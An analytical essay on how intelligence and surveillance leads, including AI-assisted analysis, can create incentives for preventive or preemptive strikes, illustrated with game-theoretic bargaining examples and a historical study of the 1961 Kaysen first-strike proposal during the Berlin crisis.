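# Intelligence leads between rival states and the incentive to strike early

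## What a window of opportunity is, and how an intelligence lead can open one

Suppose a state has found the sheds where a rival keeps its mobile missiles, and expects the rival to drive them into the hills within the week. The state can hit most of the missiles if it attacks today, but by next week the sheds will be empty and it won't know where to aim. It will lose this opportunity even though the rival still has the same missiles and neither side's army or economy has changed.

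Political scientists call a period in which a state can attack on better terms than it expects to have later a window of opportunity. For its rival, the same period is a window of vulnerability. An intelligence lead can open such a window. A state has this lead when it can find, follow and understand its rival's forces or leaders much better than the rival can do in return. Such a lead comes from intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which includes satellites, radars, drones and other sensors, along with the people and software that turn their data into knowledge of a rival. The state with the lead may attack while its knowledge is still good, and the exposed state may strike early because it fears attack.

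Most of the theory on windows of opportunity deals with slower changes, such as an army growing over several years. It applies fairly well to intelligence, with some adjustments.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

The political scientist Jack Levy's *Preventive War* defines prevention as the use of military force to head off an unfavourable shift in the balance of power between two states. A state that expects to decline reasons that war is "better now than later" because it fears that its bargaining position will weaken, that the other side's demands will grow, and that it may have to fight anyway on worse terms. Preemption is a response to an attack that a state believes is imminent, and aims to gain the advantage of moving first. A preempting state does not want war but feels it has no choice, whereas a preventing state wants war soon, though it may try to make the other side begin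 it. In 1914, for example, German leaders wanted to block the rise of Russia but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

In the missile example, a state acts preventively if it bombs the sheds because it will lose track of the missiles next week, and preemptively if it bombs them because it sees crews preparing to launch. The rival also acts preemptively if it launches because it believes bombers are on their way. A single intelligence lead can therefore give its holder a preventive motive and the exposed rival a preemptive one, and a remedy for one may not affect the other. For example, a believable assurance that no attack is coming would calm the rival but would not reduce the first state's temptation to strike while it can still find the missiles.

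Thomas Schelling, the American strategist, described how two sides' fears might reinforce each other, with each side fearing an attack because it thinks the other fears one. Stephen Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes for his course at MIT, calls this the most common account of the problem and the least realistic. He argues that states seldom see themselves as threats, so they seldom expect others to fear them. If he is right, a state with an intelligence lead may not notice the fear it is causing.

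Levy's earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, argues that the strength of the preventive motive depends on leaders' expectations about how fast their state will decline, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and what chance they have of victory. Even a limited shift in power can be enough, particularly when a rival is about to cross a military threshold, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Levy also allows for sudden shifts caused by arms sales, technological breakthroughs or "less measurable elements of military power". An intelligence lead fits that last group, although his own examples are railways, army reforms, an arms deal and a nuclear programme.

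Two of Levy's conditions have opposite effects on the incentive to strike in this case. A fast shift is more dangerous than a slow one because it leaves less time to arm, find allies or reach a settlement, and a one-week window leaves almost none. But leaders are also more likely to attack when they expect the shift to be permanent, and a state that loses track of the missiles this week may find them again next month. It then loses less by waiting than it first appears to. The incentive to strike therefore depends heavily on whether the state thinks it can regain a lost lead.

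Levy can think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself, and he prefers to treat prevention as a strategy or a motive rather than a type of war. The same caution applies to intelligence. A state that already has reasons to fight may choose when to attack based on what its satellites show, but the intelligence then explains little beyond the war's timing.

### Which side attacks: the rising state or the declining one

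A power transition is a change in which a rising state catches up with or overtakes a dominant one. The theory that such changes lead to war goes back to Thucydides, who held that the growth of Athenian power, and the alarm it caused in Sparta, made the Peloponnesian War inevitable. *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin, 1988) sets out the reasoning in stages. At first one state clearly leads, and the others accept the order it has made. As a second state grows faster, the division of territory, prestige and trade matches the real distribution of power less and less, and the other states gather into two blocs. A small crisis can then set off a war over who will lead the whole system, which Gilpin calls a hegemonic war.

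Theorists disagree about which state starts the war. A. F. K. Organski, who developed power-transition theory in its modern form, expected the rising state to attack because it is dissatisfied with rules that others wrote before it was strong. Dale Copeland argues that the attack comes mainly from the dominant state, which expects a deep decline. His view is supported by the fact that a state that grows stronger every year does better by waiting. Gilpin takes neither side, because he thinks it is often impossible to identify who began a war. He notes that historians still disagree about whether Athens or Sparta began the Peloponnesian War.

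Van Evera argues that both declining and rising states can become more aggressive. In his account, windows make declining states more aggressive for several reasons. A declining state would rather fight now than later, so it is more willing to take risks in diplomacy. Its haste also cuts negotiations short. And it has little reason to trust an agreement that its rival can break after growing stronger, which Lake and Wan (2025) describe in *Paradigm Shift* as a problem of credible commitment. Van Evera adds that rising states may become aggressive because they think their new power entitles them to higher status and a wider sphere of influence.

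None of this makes war automatic. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without a fight, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them getting nuclear weapons. Some scholars reject the theory altogether. In *The Past and Future of War*, for example, Richard Ned Lebow finds no support for it in his data on wars since 1648.

When one state has an intelligence lead, it is the one with the preventive motive, because it could lose that lead. The exposed state gains by waiting, at least until it has moved its missiles. It has a reason to attack only if it doubts that its rival will leave it alone until then. A state can also rise in one way while declining in another, for example by growing richer while its knowledge of a rival goes out of date. Levy points out that states have feared different kinds of decline. In the mid-1930s,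 France worried most about the German army, and Britain about German air power.

Leaders' beliefs about the balance of power matter more than the balance itself. Some historians think Athenian power had already peaked when the Peloponnesian War began, but as Gilpin observes, the Spartans thought time was against them, and they were by then deciding when to fight rather than whether to. Van Evera concludes that leaders often perceive windows but that real ones are rare, and he quotes Bismarck's remark that preventive war is like suicide from fear of death. Leaders can misjudge an intelligence lead even more easily than they misjudge armies and harvests, which are at least visible.

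### How an intelligence lead differs from weapons or wealth

A state usually cannot use what it knows to frighten a rival into concessions, as it can by parading tanks or testing a bomb. If it shows the rival photographs of the rival's missile sheds, the rival will empty them. Lake and Wan make this point about battle plans: revealing them might persuade the likely loser to give in, but it would also destroy the advantage they gave. Such an advantage is perishable, meaning that it disappears once the rival discovers or adapts to it. The state that holds it can act on it or keep it in reserve, but has great difficulty bargaining with it.

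Secrecy also affects which of the two dangers is greater. If a rival is unaware of how much the other side can see, it has no special reason to panic, and only the state with the lead feels pressure. A rival that suspects it is exposed may imagine a lead larger than the real one. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a 2020 study by Hersman, Younis and colleagues for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how precautions can then go wrong. A state learns that someone is watching its nuclear weapons and moves them to keep them safe. The watching state can see that its chance is about to disappear, so it now has a reason to strike before the weapons get away.

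Intelligence leads also change faster than other kinds of power. In 1914 German generals feared that in about three years they might no longer be able to win a war on two fronts. In 1904 the shift in power that Japan feared depended on Russia finishing a railway. By contrast, knowledge of a missile's location can go out of date as soon as the missile moves, and access to a rival's messages can end on the day the rival changes its codes. The lead can return almost as quickly if another satellite finds the missile or someone breaks the new code.

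Neither side can measure an intelligence lead well. Levy complains that the standard statistical indicators of national power miss even railways and army reforms. They also miss what one government knows about another. A state that has located forty of its rival's missile launchers cannot tell from that number whether the rival owns forty-one or sixty. The rival knows how many it owns but has to guess how many have been found.

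Finally, intelligence helps an attacker only if it has a weapon that can act on the information in time. Hersman and colleagues distinguish between tools that let a state anticipate what a rival will do and tools that let it interfere before the rival has finished. Their example is a drone that detects mobile missiles leaving their base early enough for its owner to destroy the missiles or the road in front of them. Without a weapon that can arrive in time, a government could still use the same pictures as a warning to alert its own forces or open talks, but they would not give it a window for attack.

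### What AI adds

Hersman and colleagues reviewed 28 technologies for watching a rival, from underwater drones to plants modified to react to chemicals or radiation. They describe AI analysis tools as software that combines different streams of data and quickly points analysts to patterns and anomalies. Their example is Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video. AI models have improved greatly since 2020, but they can still help at the same stages. The missile example shows what each stage contributes.

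Satellites and drones produce far more images than analysts can look at, so software scans all of them and passes on the few that might show a launcher. Software can also combine evidence from different sources. A radar image of a large vehicle under cloud and a radio signal from the same valley an hour later don't mean much separately, but software can match them by time and place and mark the spot for a closer look. Once it has a record of how a base looks on ordinary days, it can also flag changes, such as fuel trucks arriving twice in one night.

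With a long enough record, software can also predict movement. If launchers have usually left the base a few hours after the trucks, the software can estimate when they will leave this time, and the state can point its other sensors at the exits. Hersman and colleagues warn that a government that foresees a rival's mobilisation may want to act before the window closes, and that the rival, knowing its moves are predictable, may feel it must use its weapons or lose them.

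AI can also shorten the time between seeing a target and striking it, which may affect windows of opportunity most. If a launcher stops for an hour at each hiding place, and analysts and officers need three hours to confirm a sighting, choose a weapon and send the order, the state can watch the launcher all year and never hit it. If software cuts those three hours to twenty minutes, and a missile can reach the spot in another twenty, a window opens even though the state has bought no new sensors or weapons.

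Software cannot replace data that nobody collected, so it can only guess what is inside a tunnel that no sensor covers. It also cannot provide certainty about intentions. Crews may fuel missiles for an exercise, to move them to safety or to launch them, and all three can look the same from above. Past exercises are a doubtful guide for the software, because its data may include dozens of them and no real attack. The rival can also feed it false signals, and Hersman and colleagues list vulnerability to interference among the main risks of AI analysis.

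Better intelligence can also calm a crisis, for instance by showing that the rival's missiles are still in their sheds. Whether a particular lead made war more likely therefore depends on whether it tempted the state that held it to attack before the lead faded, and whether it rushed the exposed state into acting first.

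## When a temporary lead makes attack pay: a worked example

War destroys things both sides want to keep, so even a state that is sure of winning would do better getting the same gains by treaty. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as the central puzzle about war. In his example, two players divide $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, minus $20), and any split that gives each between $31 and $69 leaves both better off. Better odds for one player move this range but do not remove it. If that player's chance of winning rises to 70%, it will want at least $50 and the other will accept anything above $10, which still leaves $40 of room for a deal.

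A good chance of winning is therefore not enough to explain an attack. Something must also have stopped the two sides from agreeing on a split. Fearon gives two main answers. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate, so they disagree about the odds. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some split to war, but one would have an incentive to break the agreement later and nobody could force it to keep its word. Fearon allows for a third answer in principle, a prize that the two sides cannot divide. But Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that this is a commitment problem too. The states could draw lots for the prize, with the same odds as in a war but without the destruction, but the loser might refuse to hand it over.

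An intelligence lead can cause both kinds of trouble. In the calculations below, state A has found state B's mobile missiles, and B is about to move them. The numbers are illustrative.

### A window that is about to close

Suppose A and B dispute a province that yields an income of 1 every period. A discounts the future by a factor of 0.9, so an income of 1 is worth 0.9 to it if it comes one period later, 0.81 if two periods later, and so on. Holding the whole province forever is therefore worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, to A.

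If A attacks now, while it knows where the missiles are, it has a 0.7 chance of winning the province for good. War reduces A's payoff by 0.2 per period. Attacking is therefore worth (0.7 − 0.2)/0.1 = 5.

If A waits, B can give it at most the province's entire income for the current period, which is 1. B then moves its missiles, and A's chance of winning a war falls to p2. The calculation assumes, as Fearon's model does, that B, once it is stronger, leaves A only what A could get by fighting, which is p2 − 0.2 per period. Waiting is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (p2 − 0.2)/0.1.

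| A's later chance of winning (p2) | Attacking now | Waiting, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (no change) | 5 | 5.5 | Peace |
| 0.65 | 5 | 5.05 | Peace |
| 0.50 | 5 | 3.7 | War |

A attacks if it expects its later chance of winning to fall below about 0.644, the break-even point, even though both sides know the odds and would prefer a deal. When p2 is 0.5, B could keep the peace by giving A everything now and about 0.45 per period afterwards. That would leave B with 0.55 per period, whereas war would leave it with only 0.1 if its costs are the same as A's. B would gladly promise this. But once B has hidden its missiles, A can get only 0.3 by fighting, so B has no reason to give more than that. A can see this in advance, so it has no reason to believe the promise.

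This reasoning holds even if A does not fear a future attack. Fearon argues that the declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. He adds that a rising state can sometimes prevent the attack by giving up part of its new strength. B could leave some of its missiles in the sheds, for example, but A would have little reason to rely on this because B could drive them away on any night.

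The result depends heavily on who sets the terms after the shift. In Powell's more general version, bargaining fails when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the amount that peace saves. Suppose that A still made the offers after losing its lead, and that war also cost B 0.2 per period. If A's later chance of winning were 0.5, it could demand 0.7 per period instead of 0.3, and would have no reason to attack. Its chance of winning would have to fall from 0.7 to about 0.24 before attacking became the better choice. A modest loss of intelligence is therefore dangerous mainly when it also leaves A with little say over the terms.

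The table also omits temporary losses, which are common in intelligence. If A expects to lose track of the missiles for one period and then find them again permanently, waiting is worth 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05, even if B gives A nothing during that period, so A waits. If A expects to lose track of them for two periods, waiting is worth only about 4.65, so A attacks.

Retaliation has a larger effect than any of this. If B can strike back hard enough to raise A's cost from 0.2 to 0.8 per period, attack is worth (0.7 − 0.8)/0.1 = −1. A could do better by giving up the province, so no future shift in power makes attack worthwhile. Attack stops being worthwhile once the cost passes 0.6, because it is then worth less than the 1 that B can hand over at once. But an intelligence lead can reduce the cost as well as improve the odds. If A can find B's missiles, it can attempt a counterforce strike, an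 attack on the weapons themselves to prevent or limit retaliation. This might bring the cost down towards 0.2, although against nuclear weapons A would have to find nearly every launcher.

Keeping the peace can also be expensive. Powell quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the forces the United States would need to deter the Soviet Union. Eisenhower seems to have thought that deterrence would work, but he worried that the cost of maintaining those forces indefinitely would lead either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He feared that Americans might then have to ask whether they had a duty to start a war at the best available moment.

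### A lead that A cannot reveal

So far B has known what A can do. Now suppose A has found the missiles secretly, and the two sides bargain only once, over a prize worth 1. B offers A whatever it thinks A could get by fighting. It believes A's chance of winning is 0.5, so it offers 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A knows its chance is really 0.7 and it can expect 0.5 from fighting, so it refuses the offer and attacks. If B had known the truth, it would have offered 0.5 and kept 0.5 for itself, instead of the 0.1 it can expect from war.

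A could tell B about the lead, but B might not believe it. If B did, it would move the missiles, A's chance would drop to 0.5, and the offer would stay at 0.3.

Fearon thinks that something like this happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan's far better intelligence service had given its army a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in north-east Asia. Japan was willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia made no real concessions because it did not believe that Japan would dare to attack. Japan couldn't correct this mistake, because Russia had no reason to believe its boasts and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. Russia's unfinished railway gave Japan a reason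 to hurry, and Japan's secret knowledge helps to explain why Russia offered so little.

Telling B about the lead is more attractive if B would find it hard to adapt. Suppose B is a little more generous and always offers 0.1 more than it thinks A could get by fighting. If B doesn't know about the lead, it offers 0.4, and A still prefers to fight for 0.5. If B learns of the lead, it offers 0.6 if it can't move its missiles in time and 0.4 if it can. A should then reveal its lead if it thinks B has less than an even chance of moving its missiles in time.

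In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, a study of real military programmes, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long (2017) advise governments deciding whether to reveal or conceal a secret capability to consider how hard it would be to replace and how easily the rival could counter it. Their clearest case for concealment is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command systems, known from East German intelligence sources. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily. Israel's explosive pagers were also easy to counter once discovered, because they were useful only while Hezbollah trusted them. At the other extreme, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio conversations in 1983 to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept them was ordinary, and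 the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) similarly concludes that, in long peacetime rivalries, states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when the rival may be unable to respond. David Allison and Stephen Herzog published a reply, and the resulting exchange, *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), deals with the risk that technology will spread.

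A state can also try to reveal what it can do while hiding how. Green and Long think that the United States managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that stealth worked but fed them false details. Holmes (2020), reviewing their article in *Article Review 145*, also recommends showing the effect and keeping the technical data secret. This is harder with an intelligence lead. The Soviets needed to understand stealth to defeat it, but B can move its missiles without knowing how A found them. Some leads depend on features that a rival can't change so quickly. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and making a submarine quieter takes years. Even so, American leaders kept the ability secret, and after a spy ring revealed it, the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost.

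These studies are mostly about peacetime, but *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen 2024), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examines when a state should reveal a secret capability during a crisis. It uses a formal model because states hide and exaggerate their strength so often that the historical record is unreliable. In the model, an aggressor and a defender compete for something that both treat as indivisible, and neither knows the other's full strength or resolve. The results suggest three situations in which revealing makes sense. A much stronger state can reveal a capability instead of making a direct show of force if its rival has underestimated it. A state facing an equal who is gambling recklessly can do so to make the risks plain. A state whose forces have performed badly in another war, as Russia's have in Ukraine, can do so to repair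 its reputation.

A and B in the secret bargain resemble the first of these cases, because B has underestimated A. But revealing an advantage helps only if it lasts long enough for B to take it into account, and a list of B's hiding places may not last that long. Jensen recognises that revealing too early gives a rival time to develop countermeasures. His scenarios over Taiwan and the South China Sea illustrate the model but do not test it. He also cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod's older view that new capabilities are most valuable in war and that revealing them beforehand does little good. Axelrod's view suits perishable knowledge better, but it does not mean that a state should start a war to use what it knows.

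### The exposed side

If B suspects that A can see its missiles, it must also weigh whether to attack first. Suppose that B loses 60 in a war it starts. If A starts the war, B loses 70 if its forces are well hidden and 100 if they are visible, because A can then destroy more of them. If neither side attacks, B loses nothing.

Let q be B's estimate of the probability that A is about to attack. If B waits, its expected loss is 70q if its forces are hidden and 100q if they are visible. If B strikes first, it loses 60 in either case. B therefore strikes when q is above 60/70 (about 86%) if its forces are hidden, and above 60/100 (60%) if they are visible. A's intelligence lead has made B readier to attack, even if A has no intention of attacking.

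Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the American defence think tank RAND, called this threshold the "critical risk". Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, warned that if it is low, a state may rationally respond to an ambiguous sign of attack by attacking first, and that any warning system occasionally produces such signs. He applied the idea to a proposal to place unprotected American missiles in Europe. The missiles would hardly reduce what the Soviets could gain by striking first, because the Soviets could destroy them on the ground. But they would make an American first strike much worse for the Soviets, and so lower the Soviet critical risk. An intelligence lead works in much the same way, because it makes A's first strike more effective without protecting A's forces.

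Suppose a faulty radar leads B to put the chance of an attack at 70%. If B's forces are visible, its expected loss is 70 from waiting and 60 from striking, so it strikes. If its forces are hidden, the expected loss from waiting is only 49, so B can wait and check whether the radar is right.

A can do the same arithmetic. If A knows that B's forces are visible and that B has just had an alarm, it has a new reason to strike first, and B, expecting this, has a new reason to hurry. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether small initial fears could grow through this "multiplier" effect even when both sides reason correctly. He gave the example of a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may think the other is about to. Ellsberg suggested that the effect is strongest when both sides have a low critical risk.

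It isn't clear that rational states would fall into this trap. Fearon notes that Powell later argued that no such spiral arises between rational adversaries. Fearon thinks that if each state would attack only because it expected the other to, the two governments should be able to resolve this by talking. He takes more seriously the case in which each would prefer to strike first even if the other were peaceful. If each side would lose the equivalent of 0.2 of the prize by fighting, no peaceful split is safe once A's chance of winning is more than 0.4 higher when A attacks first than when B does. But he finds no leaders reasoning in such extreme terms even in July 1914, when Europeans exaggerated the value of attacking first. In his view, a first-strike advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle. That seems right, although false alarms can create a fear of attack that neither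 side chose and that the multiplier then amplifies, and they leave little time for talking.

B can raise its threshold by hiding or dispersing its forces. In the example, hiding the missiles raises it from 60% to 86%. Ellsberg recommended submarines, bombers kept in the air, and missiles that were mobile or in hardened shelters, because they protect a state's ability to retaliate without greatly improving its ability to strike first. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling likewise argued that a country can deal better with false alarms if its forces can survive an attack. Having more missiles can also help, since some are then more likely to survive. Schelling points out in *The strategy of conflict* that concern about surprise attack can therefore reverse the usual case for limiting their number.

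None of these protections is permanent. The American AI company OpenAI considers a future in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030. This could expose the submarines that nuclear powers rely on to survive a first strike.

Dispersal also takes time. While it is under way, it makes B less likely to attack in panic, but it can give A the reason to hurry that Hersman and colleagues describe. Hiding the forces before a crisis avoids most of this danger.

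### What the models leave out

The calculations assume that both governments know the odds and draw the right conclusions from them. In the closing-window example, A attacks if its later chance of winning is 0.64 and waits if it is 0.65, but no military staff can predict a war that precisely. Governments may also miss what they could infer from their rivals' behaviour. When A turns down 0.3 in the secret bargain, B ought to wonder what A knows. But Fearon says he does not know of one clear case in any crisis of leaders concluding from a rival's stubbornness that it was stronger than they had thought. Leaders often revise their view of how willing a rival is to fight, but rarely their view of how well it would do.

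The calculations also treat each state as a single person. Powell shows that if winning a war would help a government stay in office, it may choose war over a settlement that would be better for the country. The opposition would be better off promising the government a generous share of the gains from peace, but couldn't be trusted to keep the promise once in power. This motive is stronger when victory is likely and the losses from fighting are small, so an intelligence lead could strengthen it.

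Leaders may also distrust the lead itself. Green and Long describe how few officials have access to the most secret American programmes. Players in classified war games may be told only that a capability exists and will work. One organiser called this "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that a weapon may perform badly if its users have never practised with it in realistic conditions. A leader who knows this might give A a 0.7 chance of winning if the intelligence is right and only 0.3 if it is wrong. If A's chance of winning later is 0.5, waiting is worth 3.7, and attacking is better only if the leader is at least 68% sure of the intelligence.

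Finally, A may not know whether its lead is about to end. Suppose waiting is worth 5.5 to A if B leaves its missiles where they are, and 3.7 if B moves them. Attacking is worth 5, so A attacks if it thinks there is more than about a 28% chance that B will move them. If A's estimates are accurate and it attacks whenever it puts that chance at 30%, then in seven out of ten of those attacks, B would have left its missiles where they were.

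In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that this kind of uncertainty is central to preventive war. They point out that large shifts in power often come from a state's decision, such as one to build nuclear weapons. If a rival can see the programme clearly and would attack to stop it, the state has good reason not to begin. War is more likely when the rival can't tell whether a programme exists, and the rival may then attack a state that has none. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. On this view, a very clear intelligence lead may prevent some wars, because the exposed state knows it can't rearm unseen. A partial lead is more dangerous, since A may see enough to worry but not enough to tell whether B is preparing to move.

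## The United States in 1961: a first strike studied and not used

The United States had a partial lead of this kind in 1961. Its satellites had begun to show that the Soviet Union had very few missiles that could reach American cities, while the two countries were close to fighting over Berlin. A White House adviser worked out how a small surprise attack might destroy most of the Soviet weapons that threatened the United States. President Kennedy asked about the idea, but the released papers contain no sign that he came close to ordering it.

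The crisis began in June, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, met Kennedy in Vienna and demanded a German peace treaty by December that would make West Berlin a neutral "free city". According to War on the Rocks, Khrushchev had told colleagues beforehand that Kennedy understood "the correlation of forces has changed". Khrushchev had some reason for confidence, since Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviets were ahead in missiles.

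### What Washington knew, and for how long

On 21 September 1961, American intelligence agencies sharply cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles. They now thought the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers that could fire missiles at the United States. They were also more confident than before that another 250 to 300 launchers held medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and put the intercontinental force at about 50. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published most of the estimate's conclusions in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*.

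The agencies expected the small Soviet missile force to grow little until a new missile was ready in the second half of 1962, and then to reach 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. For perhaps a year, the United States would have few launchers to hit.

However, not everyone in Washington thought time was against the United States. On 5 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that American superiority would be greater in 1963 than in 1961, because the United States was building missiles in hardened shelters. The Chiefs were comparing the two forces as a whole. The success of a first strike depends on how many Soviet weapons would survive it, and that number was likely to rise even if the United States built weapons faster than the Soviet Union. Still, the Chiefs' view weakened the motive for a preventive strike.

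### The dispute over the July briefing

On 20 July, before the new estimate, Kennedy heard a secret briefing on nuclear war from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small group that prepared a study of the subject every year. A military aide, Colonel Howard Burris, took notes for Vice President Johnson, who was absent. According to Burris, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the study assumed a surprise attack in late 1963 after a period of rising tension. Burris did not record which side would attack.

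The American Prospect (1994) published the notes and concluded that the officers had presented plans for an American attack. It based this largely on Kennedy's questions. He asked whether anyone had assessed the damage a preemptive attack would do to the Soviet Union, and what would happen if an attack came in the winter of 1962. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, replied that it would be much less effective because it would involve considerably fewer missiles. The magazine took him to mean American missiles, and inferred that a window for a successful first strike would open in about December 1963.

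The study's summary, released later and included in the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), does not support this. It describes a Soviet attack that begins with submarines firing missiles at American bomber bases. The attack kills between 48 and 71 million Americans outright, and within a month of the war's start 67 million people have died in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China. Dulles's reply makes just as much sense if he meant Soviet missiles. The supposed window of late 1963 is also doubtful, because in September 1963 the subcommittee reported that neither country could avoid very severe damage even by attacking first, and Kennedy concluded that the two had reached a nuclear stalemate.

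Kennedy's question about a preemptive attack is still significant, although he probably asked it because the briefing had not covered it. A week later he told the Joint Chiefs that the critical point was to be able to use nuclear weapons at a crucial moment before the Soviets did, and asked whether the United States could decide to do so without the Soviets finding out. He was thinking about how a war over Berlin might escalate, so his concern was closer to preemption than to preventive war.

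### Kaysen's plan

The existing war plan, SIOP-62, offered few options. At full strength it would have sent about 2,300 aircraft and missiles against the Soviet Union, its allies and China, even if China had taken no part in the war. It would have killed 54% of the Soviet population, or about 108 million people, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

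Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, proposed an alternative to SIOP-62 on 5 September in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961). He asked whether the plan was an appropriate next step if the Soviets drove back three Western divisions trying to reopen the route to Berlin. He also argued that the attack would be so large that the Soviets would see it coming and would certainly retaliate. Kaysen wanted a first strike designed for this situation, small enough to achieve surprise and aimed only at weapons that could reach the United States.

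Kaysen counted 88 aim points: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 bases where bombers would stop on their way to America, and 16 points at missile sites. The attackers could wait about an hour before hitting the 26 staging bases. Of the other 62 points, 21 lay close enough to a second point for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers could cover them all. Kaysen assumed that a quarter of the force would fail to arrive, which raised the number to 55. The bombers would cross the Soviet border at many places, flying low to avoid radar, and drop all their bombs within 15 minutes of one another. He ruled out missiles for the first wave because they were unreliable and it would be hard to make them all arrive together.

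| | Kaysen's first strike | SIOP-62 at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Aim points | 88 | 1,077 |
| Attacking force | 55 bombers in the first wave | About 2,300 aircraft and missiles |
| Soviet deaths | Probably not much more than 500,000, and under 1 million | 54% of the population |
| American losses | 5 to 13 million deaths if a few megatons hit cities | At least 16 million casualties |

After the first wave, the United States would hold back most of its force and tell Khrushchev that it would spare Soviet cities if he spared American ones. Kaysen admitted that it was "a matter of speculation" whether this would work.

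Kaysen's estimate of American deaths shows how little room a first strike left for error. Anywhere from none to nearly all of the Soviet weapons could get through. Even a few megatons could kill 5 to 13 million people, because a small number of large bombs could virtually wipe out New York and Chicago. He put the yield of a single Soviet intercontinental missile at seven megatons.

The declassified text gives no estimate of deaths in Western Europe. Its only European figures are for SIOP-62, which at full strength would have caused about 4 million casualties in Eastern Europe, most of them in Poland. Kaysen suggested that fighters based in Europe and carrier aircraft could attack the missiles facing Europe right after the first wave, or that the threat to Soviet cities might deter the Soviets from firing them.

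Kaysen also worried about false alarms. If the United States launched its bombers on a mistaken warning and then recalled them, they would need about eight hours on the ground before they could fly again. The Soviets might stage a feint to cause such a recall. American commanders, knowing how weak a recall would leave them, might also refuse to accept that an alarm was false. The side with the lead could therefore persuade itself to attack preemptively, much as an exposed state might.

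### Kennedy's questions and General Power's answer

General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, gave Kennedy a summary of Kaysen's paper on 19 September. The same day, in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer*, Taylor passed on questions for General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force. The questions covered SIOP-62's alleged weaknesses, including that it was too rigid to allow a limited surprise attack if the fighting over Berlin escalated. Burr (2001) writes in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* that they also covered false alarms and whether an attack could leave out cities, China and Eastern Europe.

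Only a short record of the meeting on 20 September survives, and it contains few direct answers. Power said that the danger of a Soviet surprise attack was greatest then and in the coming year, and that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first. The note-taker added that this would presumably be after locating the essential Soviet targets. But Power did not believe the United States had located them. He said it had usable photographs of only 10% of the Soviet Union, which already showed 20 launch pads, so there might be many times more elsewhere. He wanted to resume U-2 spy flights. Lemnitzer and Taylor disputed his figures, and according to the estimate issued the next day, the United States had good coverage of more than half of the areas where such missiles were most likely to be.

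Power was the officer most willing to strike first, and he had the least faith in the intelligence that a first strike needed. In the surviving record, Kennedy did not respond to Power's advice. He asked how much information the Soviets would need to launch their missiles, and how long it would take them.

### Why the United States did not attack

The simplest reason the first strike was not used is that Kaysen proposed it as a response to "a major reverse on the ground in Western Europe", and no ground war began. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in August, but Western forces could still reach West Berlin, and Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October. Kennedy's papers therefore show what he wanted to know, but not what he would have done after losing a battle.

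The plan was also never ready. Kaysen called it "crude and sketchy" and said it needed detailed studies and exercises. On 11 October Lemnitzer defended SIOP-62 as better than anything before it and promised more flexibility in the next version. Burr reads this as a tacit rejection of Kaysen's plan, which left Kennedy with only the massive attack if he decided to use the war plan.

Even if the plan had been ready, it would have been a gamble. Kaysen allowed for eight missile sites, but the United States could target only four of them at the time. The September estimate listed five confirmed or possible missile complexes, two of which analysts had not previously suspected. Bombers could also have missed known targets. SIOP-62's planners put the average chance of exploding at least one weapon on a target at 87%, with several weapons assigned to some targets. If Kaysen's bombers had done equally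 well, and each success or failure was independent of the others, they would have hit all 16 missile aim points only about one time in nine. Bombers could have returned to the targets they missed, but by then the Soviet crews would have known they were at war.

Lemnitzer told Kennedy on 27 September that Soviet missile crews on routine standby would take one to three hours to fire, crews on alert 15 to 30 minutes, and crews with fuelled missiles 5 to 10 minutes. He said the United States could not tell how ready the launchers were. A raid lasting 15 minutes might have caught crews on standby, but Kaysen himself expected both sides to be on high alert by the time a president considered the attack.

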